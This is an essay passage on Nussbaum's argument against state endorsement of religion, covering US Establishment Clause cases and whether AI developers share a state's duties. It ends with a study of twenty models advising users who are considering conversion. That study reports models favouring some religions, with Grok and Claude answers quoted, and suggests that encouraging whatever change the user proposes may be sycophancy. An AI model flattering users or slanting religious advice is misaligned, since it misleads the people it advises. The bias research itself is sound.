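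Long before he reviewed Nussbaum's book, Smith (1987) argued in *Symbols, Perceptions, and Doctrinal Illusions* that the test is deficient as legal doctrine and that none of its likely justifications works, including O'Connor's. He thinks its appeal comes from an old wish for government to be neutral about religion, now applied to what government symbols suggest rather than to what governments do. He calls the idea of neutrality "purely formal and parasitic". A judge who is told to favour no side must already know what counts as favouring one.

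Pawtucket's display may favour Christians if it includes the nativity scene, but without it the city would be celebrating a Christian festival with only secular symbols, which some Christians would take as a snub. Nussbaum partly agrees with them. She thinks a rule that allowed only Santa, Rudolph and Barbie in public displays would come close to establishing secularism, and would rank commercial values above ethical and spiritual ones.

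Her best answer to Smith is that she does not rely on neutrality. In her 2009 reply she explains that by equality she means non-subordination. This gives the judge a definite question, whether the government has placed one group below another. The town with the plaque clearly has. It is still hard to tell which ambiguous displays do so, and more facts do not always help.

The Supreme Court heard a case about a cross on public land in the Mojave desert, built in the 1930s to honour soldiers who died in the First World War. A lawyer argued that the cross did not honour soldiers who were not Christian. Justice Antonin Scalia replied that a cross was the most common symbol of the resting place of the dead. The lawyer, whose father and grandfather were Jewish veterans, answered that this was true only of Christians, and that in the Jewish cemeteries he had visited "There is never a cross on a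 tombstone of a Jew." Schragger and Schwartzman, in *Establishment Clause Inversion in the Bladensburg Cross Case*, report that the courtroom laughed, and that Scalia then called it outrageous to conclude that the cross honoured only the Christian dead. Both men were well informed and still disagreed, so telling judges to imagine a well-informed observer would not have settled what the cross meant.

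### The Supreme Court abandons the test

Wexler notes in *The Endorsement Court* that the Supreme Court itself applied O'Connor's test in only a handful of cases. In *American Legion v. American Humanist Association* (2019), seven justices allowed a forty-foot cross to remain on public land in Bladensburg, Maryland, as a war memorial. The majority reasoned that the cross had acquired a secular meaning over time and that removing it would look hostile to religion. Schragger and Schwartzman object that the Court gave more weight to what removal would mean to the Christian majority than to what the cross already meant to everyone else. They also observe that the justices spent pages interpreting the cross while most of them were turning against tests that required such interpretation.

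The Court dropped the test altogether in *Kennedy v. Bremerton School District* (2022). Joseph Kennedy, a football coach at a public high school in Washington state, prayed on the field after games, and the district put him on leave. The Court ruled for him six to three. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that the Court had long since abandoned the endorsement test and that judges should instead look to historical practices and understandings.

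That is still the approach in 2026. Coercion remains unlawful, as does preferring one denomination to another without a very strong reason. In 2025 the Court unanimously ruled against Wisconsin for refusing a tax exemption to a Catholic charity because the charity did not try to convert the people it served or serve only Catholics. It is less clear how much a government may promote religion without forcing anyone. Louisiana, Arkansas and Texas have passed laws that put the Ten Commandments in public school classrooms, and opponents have challenged all three in court.

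None of this refutes Nussbaum's moral argument. *Kennedy* governs only how American judges read the Establishment Clause, and a practice can be lawful and still wrong people. For example, O'Connor cared about the messages government sends, but in 1988 she wrote the opinion that let the government build a road through forest sacred to several Native American tribes. She accepted that the project could devastate their religious practices, a far greater harm than a message does, but held that it neither coerced nor penalised anyone.

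The change does weaken one of Nussbaum's supporting arguments. Her 2011 article presents American law on establishment as a working example of political liberalism. She credits the idea of non-endorsement with helping people of many faiths live together without wondering whether their nation's principles are for or against them. The United States is harder to cite as an example now that its courts have rejected that idea. She also mentions India and South Africa, so she does not depend on the American example.

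England may be a better example of an established church that forces no one, since nobody there has to attend it. Biggar (2022), in *Anglican Establishment*, defends the English arrangement against Nussbaum and Rawls. He argues that it is compatible with religious freedom and political equality, and that some established orthodoxy is inevitable. Nussbaum can partly grant the second point, because the state she defends takes a stand on the equality of citizens. On the first point, the English establishment again does more than send a message, because its bishops sit in the upper house of Parliament, which gives one church a share in making law for everybody. A critic could object to that without objecting to an archbishop's part in the coronation.

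Another defence grants Nussbaum's premise that a secular doctrine can be as sectarian as a religious one. Swan, in *How Should We Treat Religion*, notes that American public schools may not teach that a religion is true, but may promote vegetarianism or teach egalitarianism as true. Nussbaum would address this mismatch by restraining state support for secular doctrines too. Swan tentatively proposes letting the state support either kind, as long as it doesn't directly coerce anyone. If religious and secular doctrines have the same standing, the remaining question is whether support without coercion wrongs anybody.

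### Feeling like an outsider

One objection to establishment is that it makes some citizens feel like outsiders in their own country. Another is that it assigns them a lower status, whatever they feel. O'Connor's language suggests both, which is partly why people conflate them. Sune Lægaard, a Danish political philosopher, distinguishes them, calling the first the alienation account and the second the symbolic equality account.

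Brudney (2005), in *On Noncoercive Establishment*, gives the first kind of reason, the *alienation argument*. He argues that a legislature should not be free to support religion by majority vote, even if it forces nobody, because such support would alienate many citizens.

Thompson (2020), in *Alienation and Establishment*, says that an argument of this type must identify who is alienated and from what, describe the experience, and explain what relationship people could or should have instead and why losing it is bad. For example, a Hindu in London might watch a Christian coronation and feel that the state belongs to other people. She is alienated from the state, and perhaps also from her fellow citizens, and the argument depends on the assumption that she ought to be able to regard the state as hers.

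How badly this harms her depends on how much her connection to the state matters in her life. Most citizens value that connection, according to a passage Thompson quotes that makes the same point about harm. A hermit may not care at all whether the state feels like his. Thompson also records the political theorist Bhikhu Parekh's suggestion that people may feel alienated in two ways. They may think their state treats them unfairly, or they may not feel that it is their state in the first place.

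The argument has trouble with people whose feelings are unusual. If feeling alienated were enough to show a wrong, an extremely sensitive citizen could veto any public symbol. Counting only justified feelings would avoid this, but to decide whether the Hindu's feeling is justified, we have to look at what the state did and what its act conveyed about her. The symbolic equality account then explains what is wrong, and her feeling is at most a sign of it.

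Members of a majority can feel estranged from their country too, as Christians in Bladensburg might have if a court had ordered their cross taken down. Thompson answers that members of a majority in this position misdescribe their experience, deliberately or not. He suggests that they feel anxious about losing their standing, or resentful at having lost it. This may be true of many of them, but it is an awkward reply for someone who asks us to take minorities' reports of their own feelings seriously. It also depends on a judgement about who was entitled to what.

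Thompson notes that Cécile Laborde endorsed a version of the alienation argument until at least 2013 but had become a critic of it by 2017, when she published *Liberalism's Religion*. In that book she asks instead whether a state's symbols deny some citizens equal standing, which depends partly on how vulnerable their group already is in that society.

Nussbaum makes the second kind of argument. In a note on O'Connor's phrase about sending a message, she explains the message as what people can reasonably understand a policy to mean, namely that the government prefers one doctrine and that those who hold it are a privileged group of citizens. A policy can mean this even if nobody feels hurt. For example, a contented Hindu who loves coronations could still have a lower public rank than her Anglican neighbour.

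The maker of an AI assistant would need different evidence under each of the two accounts, although applying either to a company goes beyond what these writers argue. On the alienation account, the company could survey its users to find out whether religious people feel less welcome after asking about God. On the symbolic equality account, it would have to consider what an informed user could reasonably take the answer to imply about people like her. Two informed users might still disagree, as Scalia and the lawyer did about the cross.

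### Evidence about minorities

Some evidence counts against the factual claim in the alienation argument. If establishment alienates religious minorities, they should have less confidence in civil institutions where the government supports religion more. Thompson reports that Nahshon Perez, Jonathan Fox and Jennifer McClure (2017) found the opposite. Minorities tended to have more confidence where the state supported religion more, and the researchers drew this conclusion even for arrangements that gave religions unequal influence on the government.

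This correlation does not show that establishment makes minorities trust the state. Countries with established churches may have better courts or more generous welfare systems, and minorities may be responding to those. Confidence in parliament is also different from a sense of belonging. The Hindu in London might trust Parliament to pass sensible laws and still feel that it belongs to other people.

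David Miller, a political theorist at Oxford, accepts that confidence is an imperfect measure of whether people feel alienated. But he argues that if establishment marginalised minorities, it would be surprising if their confidence did not suffer at all. This inference is reasonable for large effects but weaker for small ones, which differences between countries could easily hide. One possible explanation for the finding is the sociologist Tariq Modood's view that some religious minorities may welcome an established majority church.

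Michael Schmitt and colleagues (2010) found evidence that points the other way in *Identity Moderates the Effects of Christmas Displays on Mood, Self-Esteem, and Inclusion*. They had people in Canada answer questions about themselves in a small room, with or without a small Christmas display. In the first study, people who did not celebrate Christmas felt worse when the display was there, while those who did celebrate it mostly felt better. The second study compared Christians with Buddhists and Sikhs and found a similar pattern. The harm seemed to come at least partly from feeling less included.

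Because participants were randomly assigned to sit with the display, the experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between countries. It supports the claim that a majority's religious symbols can make other people feel left out, even when the symbols are small and nobody draws attention to them. But it measured feelings over a few minutes, so it cannot show whether people get used to such displays or grow more estranged over the years. The two findings are therefore compatible, since a Sikh may feel a little excluded by a Christmas tree and still trust the courts.

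The experiment matters less to the symbolic equality account than it may seem to. A small tree in a laboratory lowered some people's mood even though it was not a government's verdict on anyone. People can therefore feel excluded when nobody has ranked them, so a developer who found that some users felt unwelcome would not yet know whether its assistant had demeaned them.

The finding about confidence does not refute the symbolic equality account either, because people can trust institutions that rank them below others. Many women trusted governments that denied them the vote. But Nussbaum cannot treat what minorities think as irrelevant, because public symbols get their meaning largely from how people in a society understand them. If well-informed Hindus, Muslims and atheists in England mostly regarded the coronation as an old ceremony that implied nothing about their standing, that would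 be evidence that it did not rank them below Anglicans. Neither study measured this. To find out, researchers would have to ask members of minorities what they think an official symbol implies about their place in the country and, separately, how it makes them feel.

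## A public school teacher who prefers reason to faith

A public school teacher is paid by the state, and her pupils have to listen to her. If she tells them that reason is a better guide to life than faith, it is hard to say whether they have heard their government's view or only hers. Nussbaum discusses this case near the end of her 2011 article. Because the teacher falls between a government and a private person, the case helps show which features of a government Nussbaum's argument requires. AI companies have only some of those features.

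### What the teacher may say

Nussbaum answers rationalists who think most societies have gone wrong by basing their politics on unreasoning deference to tradition and authority, a view she suggests Kant and Mill held. These rationalists can see that political liberalism already relies on evidence and argument in politics. But they find it intolerable that a public school teacher may recommend argument over faith only for the purposes of citizenship, and not as the best way to deal with life's problems in general.

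Nussbaum accepts that the teacher may not tell pupils to live by reason and not by faith, because that would denigrate those whose religions are not rationalist. The teacher may still say that argument is crucial when citizens with different views debate fundamental questions, and she may recommend it as part of a particular activity, such as scientific testing. Nussbaum expects secular rationalists to disagree, and she is not sure where the debate would go from there.

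In a science lesson the rule is easy to apply. The teacher can mark down a lab report if its only evidence is that the pupil prayed about the result. But if the same pupil says she feels called to be a nun, the teacher must not tell her that faith is a poor basis for that decision.

Lessons in critical thinking are a harder case. In her 2006 article on education, Nussbaum argues that schools should teach children to think critically about their own traditions, as Socrates did. Her answer to parents who object is that "Democracy needs citizens who can think for themselves, rather than deferring to authority". This is a political reason, so it fits her rule. But a girl whose family values obedience to its church may well hear it as a judgment on her parents. It is not obvious how a teacher could encourage her for years to question authority as a citizen without also encouraging her to question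 it as a believer.

Nussbaum also lets schools teach things that some parents object to. In *Mozert v. Hawkins* (1987), a Baptist mother wanted her children excused from a series of primary school readers that showed different American ways of life and asked children to imagine living them. She thought the Bible contained everything her children needed to know. The court ruled against her. One judge distinguished civil tolerance, which schools may teach, from theological tolerance, which would require pupils to accept beliefs about other people's salvation. Nussbaum agrees with him, because the children will share a country with people of other religions and need to know something about them. She wants the classroom to be "normatively silent" on the existence of God, though teachers may describe the variety of beliefs in their society.

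An assistant therefore does what Nussbaum asks of a teacher when it answers "Is there a God?" by fairly describing what different people believe. Whether its developer has a duty to build it that way depends on why the teacher has a duty to answer that way.

### Two reasons for the teacher's silence

Rawls thought judges, legislators and voters have a *duty of civility*. When they decide fundamental political questions, they should give one another reasons that do not depend on a comprehensive doctrine. In a footnote, Nussbaum says it is unclear whether this duty covers teachers who talk about reason and faith. One could argue that it does, because public education influences a person's whole life as a citizen. Schools would then belong to the *basic structure*, Rawls's term for the main institutions that shape people's prospects.

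Nussbaum allows that someone might resist this argument and let teachers defend rationalism in class. But she insists that a teacher who does so must make clear that the nation does not rest on the truth of rationalism and that she is only discussing a doctrine of her own.

These two reasons call for different remedies. By telling pupils that the opinion is her own, the teacher can remove most of the danger that they will mistake it for the nation's, but this does much less about the danger of the school's influence on their lives. A devout boy still has to spend the year with a teacher who marks his essays and has told his classmates that families like his live the wrong way.

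Nussbaum does not choose between the two reasons, because under either one the teacher should never present rationalism as the nation's creed. The choice matters more for a developer. A company could easily print "these are not anybody's official views" under every answer, and that would nearly solve the problem if the only danger were that users might mistake the answers for official views.

### What churches and citizens may do

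Other passages in the same article count strongly against extending the argument to companies. Nussbaum says that citizens may criticise one another's doctrines, religious or secular, in the background culture, and that they owe one another no civility in Rawls's sense when they do. People and groups may also try to convert others. She has no sympathy with the Indian states that have restricted proselytism out of what she calls a phobia about conversion. She objects to a government converting people, because this always sets up a hierarchy among its citizens.

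One participant in the discussion on Butterflies and Wheels reads Nussbaum's earlier remarks about Mill in the same way. He writes that Mill's followers will naturally show public disrespect for Calvinism, and that this disrespect is a problem only when it comes from the state.

Nussbaum exempts private groups regardless of their size. The Catholic Church has more than a billion members, runs schools and hospitals worldwide, and teaches that people outside it are wrong about some of the most important questions. In her view, it may continue to do so, and its critics may continue to say it is wrong. It is hard to see why a company with a chatbot should have less freedom than the Church.

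The exemption has limits. *Beyond Rights*, an essay on how liberal states should respond to hateful views, argues that rights do not make civil society a private space "immune" from public values, and that liberals should protect groups from coercion but also oppose them when they challenge liberalism's core values. Nussbaum could accept much of this, since she lets the state condemn racism while protecting racists' freedom to speak. A church that taught that black people should be second-class citizens would wrong them, even though the state should not close it down.

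So we cannot conclude from freedom of speech that a developer's default answers do no one any wrong. But a church that merely calls Hinduism false is different from a racist church. Nussbaum treats the first church's preaching as a normal part of life in a free society, not as a wrong that the state must tolerate. Anyone who objects to an assistant that gives opinions about God therefore has to explain why its answers are worse than such a sermon.

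### Four features that could explain the difference

The four features below are meant to explain why a government's verdict is worse than a neighbour's. They draw on Nussbaum's writings, but the list and its application to developers extend her argument.

A government speaks in the name of all its citizens. If it declares Christianity the best religion, it does so on behalf of its Hindu citizens too, who then belong to a body that officially disagrees with them about their own lives. A columnist who writes "we now know that religion is a mistake" has not been appointed to speak for anyone else.

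A government also has *pervasive influence*, because the same body that praises Christianity runs courts, schools and hospitals. It is *hard to avoid*, since most people cannot easily move to another country. It can also *rank persons rather than opinions* by suggesting that some citizens count for less, not just that they are mistaken.

| | State church | Public school teacher | Newspaper columnist | Developer |
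|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaks in the name of all? | Yes. The state adopts the creed on behalf of every citizen. | Partly. The state employs her, but she can say that an opinion is her own. | No. He writes under his own name. | No. Users are its customers, and it has no authority to speak for them. |
| Pervasive influence? | Yes, through the state behind it. | Yes, for her pupils. She teaches them for years and marks their work. | Rarely. Readers spend a few minutes a week with him. | Possibly. Some people consult an assistant about almost everything, but it controls few of their prospects. |
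| Hard to avoid? | Yes. People can skip the services but cannot easily change their state. | Yes. Children have to go to school and seldom choose their teacher. | No. Readers can turn the page. | Usually not. Rivals are easy to try, unless a school or an employer has chosen the assistant. |
| Ranks persons? | Yes, on Nussbaum's account, even if it forces nobody. | Yes, if she calls faith an inferior way to live. | Only if he says or clearly implies that some people count for less. | It depends on the answer. A company's bare disagreement does not carry a ranking as a state's may. |

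The columnist differs from the state church in every row, so we cannot learn which feature matters by comparing the two. Cases that share only some features with the state church are more useful.

Parents influence a child more than any school does, and a young child cannot leave them. Yet Nussbaum's state lets parents raise a child in their religion and tell her the neighbours are wrong. So pervasive influence on a captive audience cannot be enough reason to forbid such teaching, at least when the speaker does not rank some people below others.

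A company might own the houses, the only shop and the factory in a town, and announce in its newsletter every week that Baptists are the best sort of people. The company does not speak in the name of its Methodist workers, but they would have good reason to wonder whether Baptists will be promoted ahead of them. Their complaint seems much like the one that non-Christians have against a Christian government in Nussbaum's argument.

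A king without any power is the opposite case. Suppose he speaks for the nation on ceremonial occasions and calls Anglicans his truest subjects. He cannot affect anybody's prospects, but a Hindu could still complain that her own head of state has ranked her below Anglicans.

The company and the king both seem to wrong people, although the company lacks the authority to speak for everyone and the king lacks influence. Both rank people. Authority and influence help to explain when an opinion about a religion also becomes a ranking of the people who follow it. The king's opinion becomes one because he speaks for the nation, and the company's because it can act on its preference.

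A defender of Nussbaum's strict line could reply that the company commits a different wrong, because the newsletter is a warning of discrimination and the workers' real complaint is about promotions and rents. That reply is plausible, but Nussbaum herself objects to official doctrines partly because institutions that pervade people's lives rest on them. If worries about prospects are a separate complaint in the company town, they may be a separate complaint in her argument too.

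### How many people use assistants, and whether they can leave

Assistants reach far more people than a columnist does. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* (2026) gives OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion active ChatGPT users, up 200 million in two months. Palazzolo and Holmes, in *The Secrets OpenAI Revealed About ChatGPT*, describe a study by the company in which the share of queries unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in a year. Most of these non-work queries came from people looking up information as they would on Google, so the rise does not show that people had begun to ask ChatGPT how to live.

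Estimates of ChatGPT's dominance differ a lot. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gives that share for September 2026 across the websites and apps of six chatbots, where no other maker reached 10%. But in June, Hale's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026) had reported that ChatGPT was losing ground to Google's Gemini. According to a Chinese report on the same research, 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026), ChatGPT had 46.4% of the market at the end of May, Gemini 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude 10.3%.

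The 81% estimate is a share of sessions, while the June shares match each assistant's monthly users, who numbered over 1.1 billion for ChatGPT, 662 million for Gemini and 245 million for Claude. Somebody who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a month would count as one monthly user of each. Both estimates could be about right if many people have tried a rival but still take most of their questions to ChatGPT.

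Neither number shows that people cannot switch assistants. ChatGPT's share of users fell because users have been moving between products. An assistant may be popular simply because people like it, and a book does not have to be neutral just because it sells well.

But leaving helps only if the other assistants answer differently. Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* describes a study in which Americans rated the answers several models gave to contentious political questions in the late summer of 2025. On average, they saw a left-wing slant in all the major models except Gemini. They saw the most in Grok, even though Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes it, is well known for attacking "woke" AI and wanted a different slant.

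Those models are now more than a year old, and religion may not follow the pattern of politics. In *When AI Takes Sides on Questions of Faith*, Israelsen, Carty and colleagues (2026) tested twenty models and found that all of them treated some religions more favourably than others, but which religions they favoured varied by model. A believer whose religion is treated unfavourably by one assistant might therefore find another that treats it better.

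Rival products also do little for a user who has never suspected a slant in her assistant's answers. According to Free Systems, almost 90% of the American city newspapers that covered politics in 1870 advertised their connection to a party. A Democrat who bought a Republican paper knew its slant. Users of an assistant cannot easily see which assumptions shaped an answer. They also tend to treat the assistant as an adviser, whereas newspaper readers know they are one audience among many.

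People cannot always escape an insult by leaving. A "Whites only" sign on a public fountain demeans even the black people who never go near it. If a default answer did give believers a lower standing, those who switched to another assistant would avoid hearing it but would still have the lower standing. So the freedom to switch counts mainly against the claim that assistants have as much hold over people's lives as a government does.

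### When somebody else chooses the assistant

The case for applying Nussbaum's argument is much stronger when users did not choose the assistant. Suppose a public school gives every pupil the same assistant for homework. A fourteen-year-old asks it whether she should pray about a decision, and it tells her that grown-ups rely on reason. The school has then told her, through software, something that Nussbaum says its teachers may not tell her.

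Nussbaum's argument doesn't have to be extended to companies to cover this case, because the government chose the assistant and gave it to the children. The school should change the settings or buy a different product. The developer may have no duty under Nussbaum's argument, but if it wants to sell to public schools, it has a practical reason to offer a default that the teacher in her example could use.

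Schools have alternatives to silence about how to live. *Moral Education in the Liberal State* argues that political liberals should not support a monopoly of one approach in state-sponsored education, and should give reasonable citizens latitude to choose the worldview in which their children grow up. For AI assistants, this would mean letting families choose between, say, a Catholic assistant, a secular one and one that only describes what people believe. This would respect a Catholic family that regards deliberate silence about God as a kind of secular teaching. But it would give children less practice with other people's views, and Nussbaum sided with the school in *Mozert* because she wanted children to have that practice.

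Offices are a less clear case, since most employers are not governments. Another participant in the Butterflies and Wheels discussion thinks that extra limits on speech make sense where people are not free to walk away, as at work. His example is a Jewish employee whose boss keeps using a slur. The employee has grounds for complaint because he cannot respond the same way without risking his job.

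An assistant that a firm requires its staff to use is somewhat like that boss, because an employee cannot choose to stop using it. But she can contradict it rudely without consequence. The comparison is closer if the firm also uses the assistant to assess her work.

American broadcasting offers a precedent for putting duties on private speakers whom people cannot easily replace. From 1949, the Fairness Doctrine required licensed stations to cover controversial political issues and present contrasting views. As Free Systems explains, this was partly because frequencies were scarce, so the market could not be relied on to bring every relevant argument to the public. The government dropped the rule in 1987, partly because Americans by then had many other sources. Many people also thought it had led stations to avoid controversy altogether.

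The precedent supports the idea that a private speaker's duties can grow with its hold on an audience, but not the idea that a biased station demeaned its listeners. The rule was meant to let people hear both sides, and a listener could complain that she heard only one even if the station agreed with her on everything. Likewise, a user who wants a fuller answer about God may have a good complaint that has nothing to do with her standing.

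### A developer's freedom to take sides

The simplest argument against applying Nussbaum's view to developers is that they have no citizenship to give or withhold. OpenAI cannot make a user a second-class citizen by disagreeing with her, because she keeps the same vote and rights in court. At most it can treat her as a lesser customer, and a customer has less at stake than a citizen and can switch to another company.

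Developers also have opinions they may want to express. A Catholic charity, for example, might train an assistant to answer as a Catholic would and say so on its front page. Few Protestants would feel that the charity had lowered their standing, and Nussbaum's defence of groups that try to convert people easily covers it. If the charity may do this, it is unclear why a larger company with an atheist founder may not openly build an atheist assistant.

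But this defence works best for a stance that someone has adopted. If a company's assistant usually sides with atheists only because its raters liked such answers, the company cannot claim to have been expressing its convictions, since it may have none on the subject. Interfering with such a default would barely limit anyone's freedom of conscience, although the company would still have a reason to resist a government that wanted to write its answers.

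The more deliberately the company adopts a doctrine, the better its claim to be exercising the freedom of a church or a newspaper. But a deliberate doctrine also looks more like an official view, which is what made an established church objectionable. Labeling the doctrine openly strengthens the company's claim without strengthening the objection, as long as the company speaks only for itself. Hiding a doctrine in a product the company advertises as neutral would be harder to defend, mainly because it would deceive customers, including those who share the doctrine.

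### How far the argument reaches

If only someone who speaks in the name of all can commit the wrong Nussbaum describes, developers cannot commit it on their own. A Muslim whose assistant told her that her religion was false would have no more grievance about her standing than if she had read the same thing in a newspaper, though the assistant could be tactless or mistaken and might be a bad product for a mixed public. Nussbaum's argument would then apply to the governments that put assistants into schools and public offices. This reading fits Nussbaum's text best. It explains why a teacher might be free to defend rationalism after saying that she speaks only for herself, and why a huge church may preach while a small state may not.

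If a developer has duties whenever its pervasive influence turns an opinion into a ranking, a disclaimer will not free it from them. Those duties would also come in degrees. ChatGPT's developer would have to be more careful than a rival with a few thousand users, and a company could acquire duties in 2026 that it did not have in 2022, without changing its answers. Some people will find that reasonable and others far too vague to act on. This standard would also apply well beyond AI, to search engines and to a church that runs the only school and hospital in a district. To accept it, Nussbaum would have to qualify what she says about the background culture, and nothing in her article suggests that she wants to.

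Even on this broader reading, the right thing to measure is an assistant's power to act on the views it expresses, not its number of users. The company in the company town wrongs Methodists because it can act on its preference for Baptists, whereas a chatbot that someone consults at home about God usually cannot act on anything. That could change as companies give assistants more to do. Suppose an employer uses the same model to sort job applications. A Muslim applicant who has read in the model's default answers that devout people are less rational than others would have some reason to worry about how it will score her.

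## A user who is thinking of changing religion

People ask ChatGPT about religion roughly 70 million times a week, according to OpenAI's analysis of a year of requests up to September 2026 (The Christian Post, *ChatGPT gets 70M requests about religion weekly*, 2026). About 45% of the requests concerned Islam, 34% Christianity, 4% Hinduism, 2% Judaism and 1% Buddhism. Tejeda y Moreno (2026), in *OpenAI’s Religion Report But No Breakdown for Pagan Requests*, asks how the company recognises and counts requests about smaller religions such as modern Paganism.

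About 22 million requests a week were about studying religious texts and 16 million about practices and holidays. A similar number were about beliefs, meaning and spiritual guidance. It is unclear how many came from people thinking of changing religion, but one in a thousand would be 70,000 a week. OpenAI's researchers wrote that AI "is not — and should not become — an arbiter of religious truth". That role is hard to avoid when a lifelong Hindu tells an assistant she feels drawn to Catholicism and asks what it thinks.

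### Every conversion in both directions

Israelsen and colleagues put this kind of question to twenty models in May 2026. They chose fourteen identities: Catholic, evangelical Protestant, mainline Protestant, Sunni, Shia, Hindu, Buddhist, Sikh, Jewish, Bahá'í, Latter-day Saint, Jehovah's Witness, atheist and agnostic. The simulated user had belonged to one group all her life, felt drawn to another and wanted the model's thoughts. The researchers asked each model about all 182 possible switches, with no user profile, earlier conversation or system prompt, so the 3,640 answers were default outputs.

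Another model, GPT 5.4, scored each answer from 1, for strongly discouraging the move, to 7, for strongly encouraging it. To check these scores, six people in the research group rated 28 of the answers. They agreed closely with one another (a correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect), and GPT 5.4 agreed with their average almost as well (0.90). It was within one point of them 88% of the time. The agreement is good, but 28 answers is a small sample. GPT 5.4's instructions described the task as detecting bias, and the human raters had this in mind too.

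The paper summarises each model with two main measures. For a religion *r*, *J<sub>r</sub>* is the average score of answers to people who want to join, and *L<sub>r</sub>* is the average for people who want to leave. *R* is the number of religions and *m* is 4, the midpoint of the scale.

Supportiveness = (1/*R*) × Σ (*J<sub>r</sub>* + *L<sub>r</sub>* − 2*m*)

Asymmetry = (1/*R*) × Σ |*J<sub>r</sub>* − *L<sub>r</sub>*|

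Suppose there are only three religions, A, B and C. A model's answers score 6 for each move to A and 2 for each move to C. They score 4 for a move from A to B and 6 for a move from C to B.

| Religion | Joining (*J*) | Leaving (*L*) | *J* + *L* − 8 | Gap between *J* and *L* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

The model's supportiveness is (1 + 1 + 0)/3, or about 0.67, so it mildly encourages people to convert. Its asymmetry is (3 + 1 + 4)/3, or about 2.67, because its answers favor joining A and leaving C. A model that scored 5 on every answer would have a supportiveness of 2, and one that scored 3 on every answer would have a supportiveness of −2, both with an asymmetry of 0. Israelsen and colleagues think either of these consistent policies would be defensible.

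All twenty models showed some asymmetry, but random variation alone would produce that because asymmetry cannot be negative. The better evidence is that the same patterns appeared again when the researchers repeated the test. They also reworded the question for three models and four religions, for example by saying that the user had already decided to convert. The scores changed, but the religions kept roughly the same relative positions.

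The measure is also relative, because every answer counts as joining one religion and leaving another. A model therefore cannot favour one religion without disfavouring at least one other. If a model's answers scored 5 for every conversion except those to the Jehovah's Witnesses, which scored 2, the other thirteen groups would each average 5 for joining and about 4.8 for leaving. All thirteen would look slightly favoured, although the model treats conversions among them identically.

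### Who was favoured

The models favoured Catholicism most. All twenty supported joining it more than leaving it, and all twenty did the opposite for the Jehovah's Witnesses. On average they also favoured the Bahá'í Faith and Sikhism, and disfavoured atheism and agnosticism. America Magazine (2026) adds that they somewhat disfavoured Latter-day Saints and somewhat favoured mainline Protestants.

Atheism and the Jehovah's Witnesses both fared worse than Catholicism, but in different ways. The odds that a model would encourage someone to join were 67% lower for the Jehovah's Witnesses than for Catholicism, but only 17% lower for atheism. The odds that it would encourage someone to leave were 58% higher for the Jehovah's Witnesses and 103% higher for atheism.

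Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured Buddhism, while Grok 4.20, GPT 5.4 and two Chinese models strongly disfavoured it, so it looks evenly treated when results are averaged across models. Grok 4.20 favoured atheism and agnosticism, against the general trend. The models disagreed too much on nine of the fourteen groups for the researchers to report a common direction.

Grok 4.20 was by far the most uneven. It told a Catholic drawn to Buddhism that many Catholics want things such as meditation and "you don't need to abandon Catholicism to practice them", and it warned against "spiritual tourism". It told a Buddhist drawn to Catholicism that they were brave and that the attraction "may be what Christians call grace". GPT 5.4 scored the first answer 2 and the second 7.

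Baylor University's *Baylor Joins Multi-University Consortium to Launch First Cross-Faith AI Benchmark* reports that models from Anthropic and Meta showed the least bias. Anthropic's models were the only ones that discouraged conversion on average. The other companies' models tended to encourage whatever change the user proposed, which may partly be *sycophancy*, the tendency of assistants to tell users what they want to hear.

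### Do the models favour agnosticism?

In the religious press, by contrast, Christianity Daily's *Study finds AI models most favor agnosticism* (June 2026) and Premier Christian News' *Study finds AI shows bias in religious responses* both reported that models responded positively to agnosticism 70% of the time, to the Bahá'í Faith 63% and to Catholicism 61%. The lowest figures were 33% for evangelical Protestantism, 32% for Sunni Islam and 3.1% for the Jehovah's Witnesses.

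These figures come from the same research. Premier Christian News attributes them to the Consortium for Evaluating Faith and Ethics in AI (CEFE-AI), a group of four religious universities that published the data from the conversion study. The articles mention fourteen models instead of twenty because they took that number from the consortium's other test, which measured how often answers mention religion.

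The figures differ because, according to the consortium's public charts, the percentages count only answers to people who want to join a group. The paper's ranking subtracts support for leaving from support for joining. Models readily encouraged people to become agnostic, but they were even readier to encourage agnostics to take up a religion. So agnosticism can have the highest score for joining and still rank among the disfavoured groups.

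Sunni Islam shows the opposite pattern. Few answers encouraged anyone to join it, yet the paper finds that Muslims were treated about evenly, which suggests that few answers encouraged leaving it either. The paper's ranking would not show that someone considering Sunni Islam gets a less friendly answer than someone considering agnosticism.

Israelsen and colleagues also measure *dispersion*, which captures such differences. They add up how far each religion's joining and leaving scores are from the model's averages, then divide by the number of religions. A model that encouraged every move into or out of agnosticism and discouraged every move into or out of Islam could have no asymmetry for either, but its dispersion would be high. Among six models they studied closely, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest dispersion and Grok 4.20 the highest.

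### Is it bias?

The paper takes no position on whether the pattern is religious bias, because religions differ in ways that ought to affect advice. Some do not accept new members, and some require much more of converts or are more likely to divide families. An assistant that gave the same encouragement to someone joining a relaxed congregation and someone joining a strict one might be ignoring something important to the user.

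The consortium has been less cautious elsewhere. It presented the finding on slides headed "Conversion Bias" (CEFE-AI, 2026). David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University who leads the consortium's academic work, told Sinai and Synapses that the unevenness is a bias that developers should remove. He said anyone could make a "laundry list of grievances about any religion", so it is unfair to recite one only to people who want to become Jehovah's Witnesses.

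Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a Jewish user drawn to the Jehovah's Witnesses about failed predictions of the end of the world, and about families who cut off relatives for leaving. The risk of being cut off matters to anyone about to join, and a good friend who knew about it would mention it. But it matters just as much to someone about to leave, and the models tended to encourage Jehovah's Witnesses to leave. Concern about family breakdown can explain why the models were cool towards joining much better than it can explain why they encouraged leaving. A defender of the models could reply that shunning is a good reason to want to leave.

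Researchers could learn more by describing a religious group's practices to the models, including its rules about shunning and medical treatment, without naming the group. If the answers were friendlier than when the group was named, the models would be reacting to the name. If the answers were no friendlier, that would support the paper's caution about calling the pattern bias.

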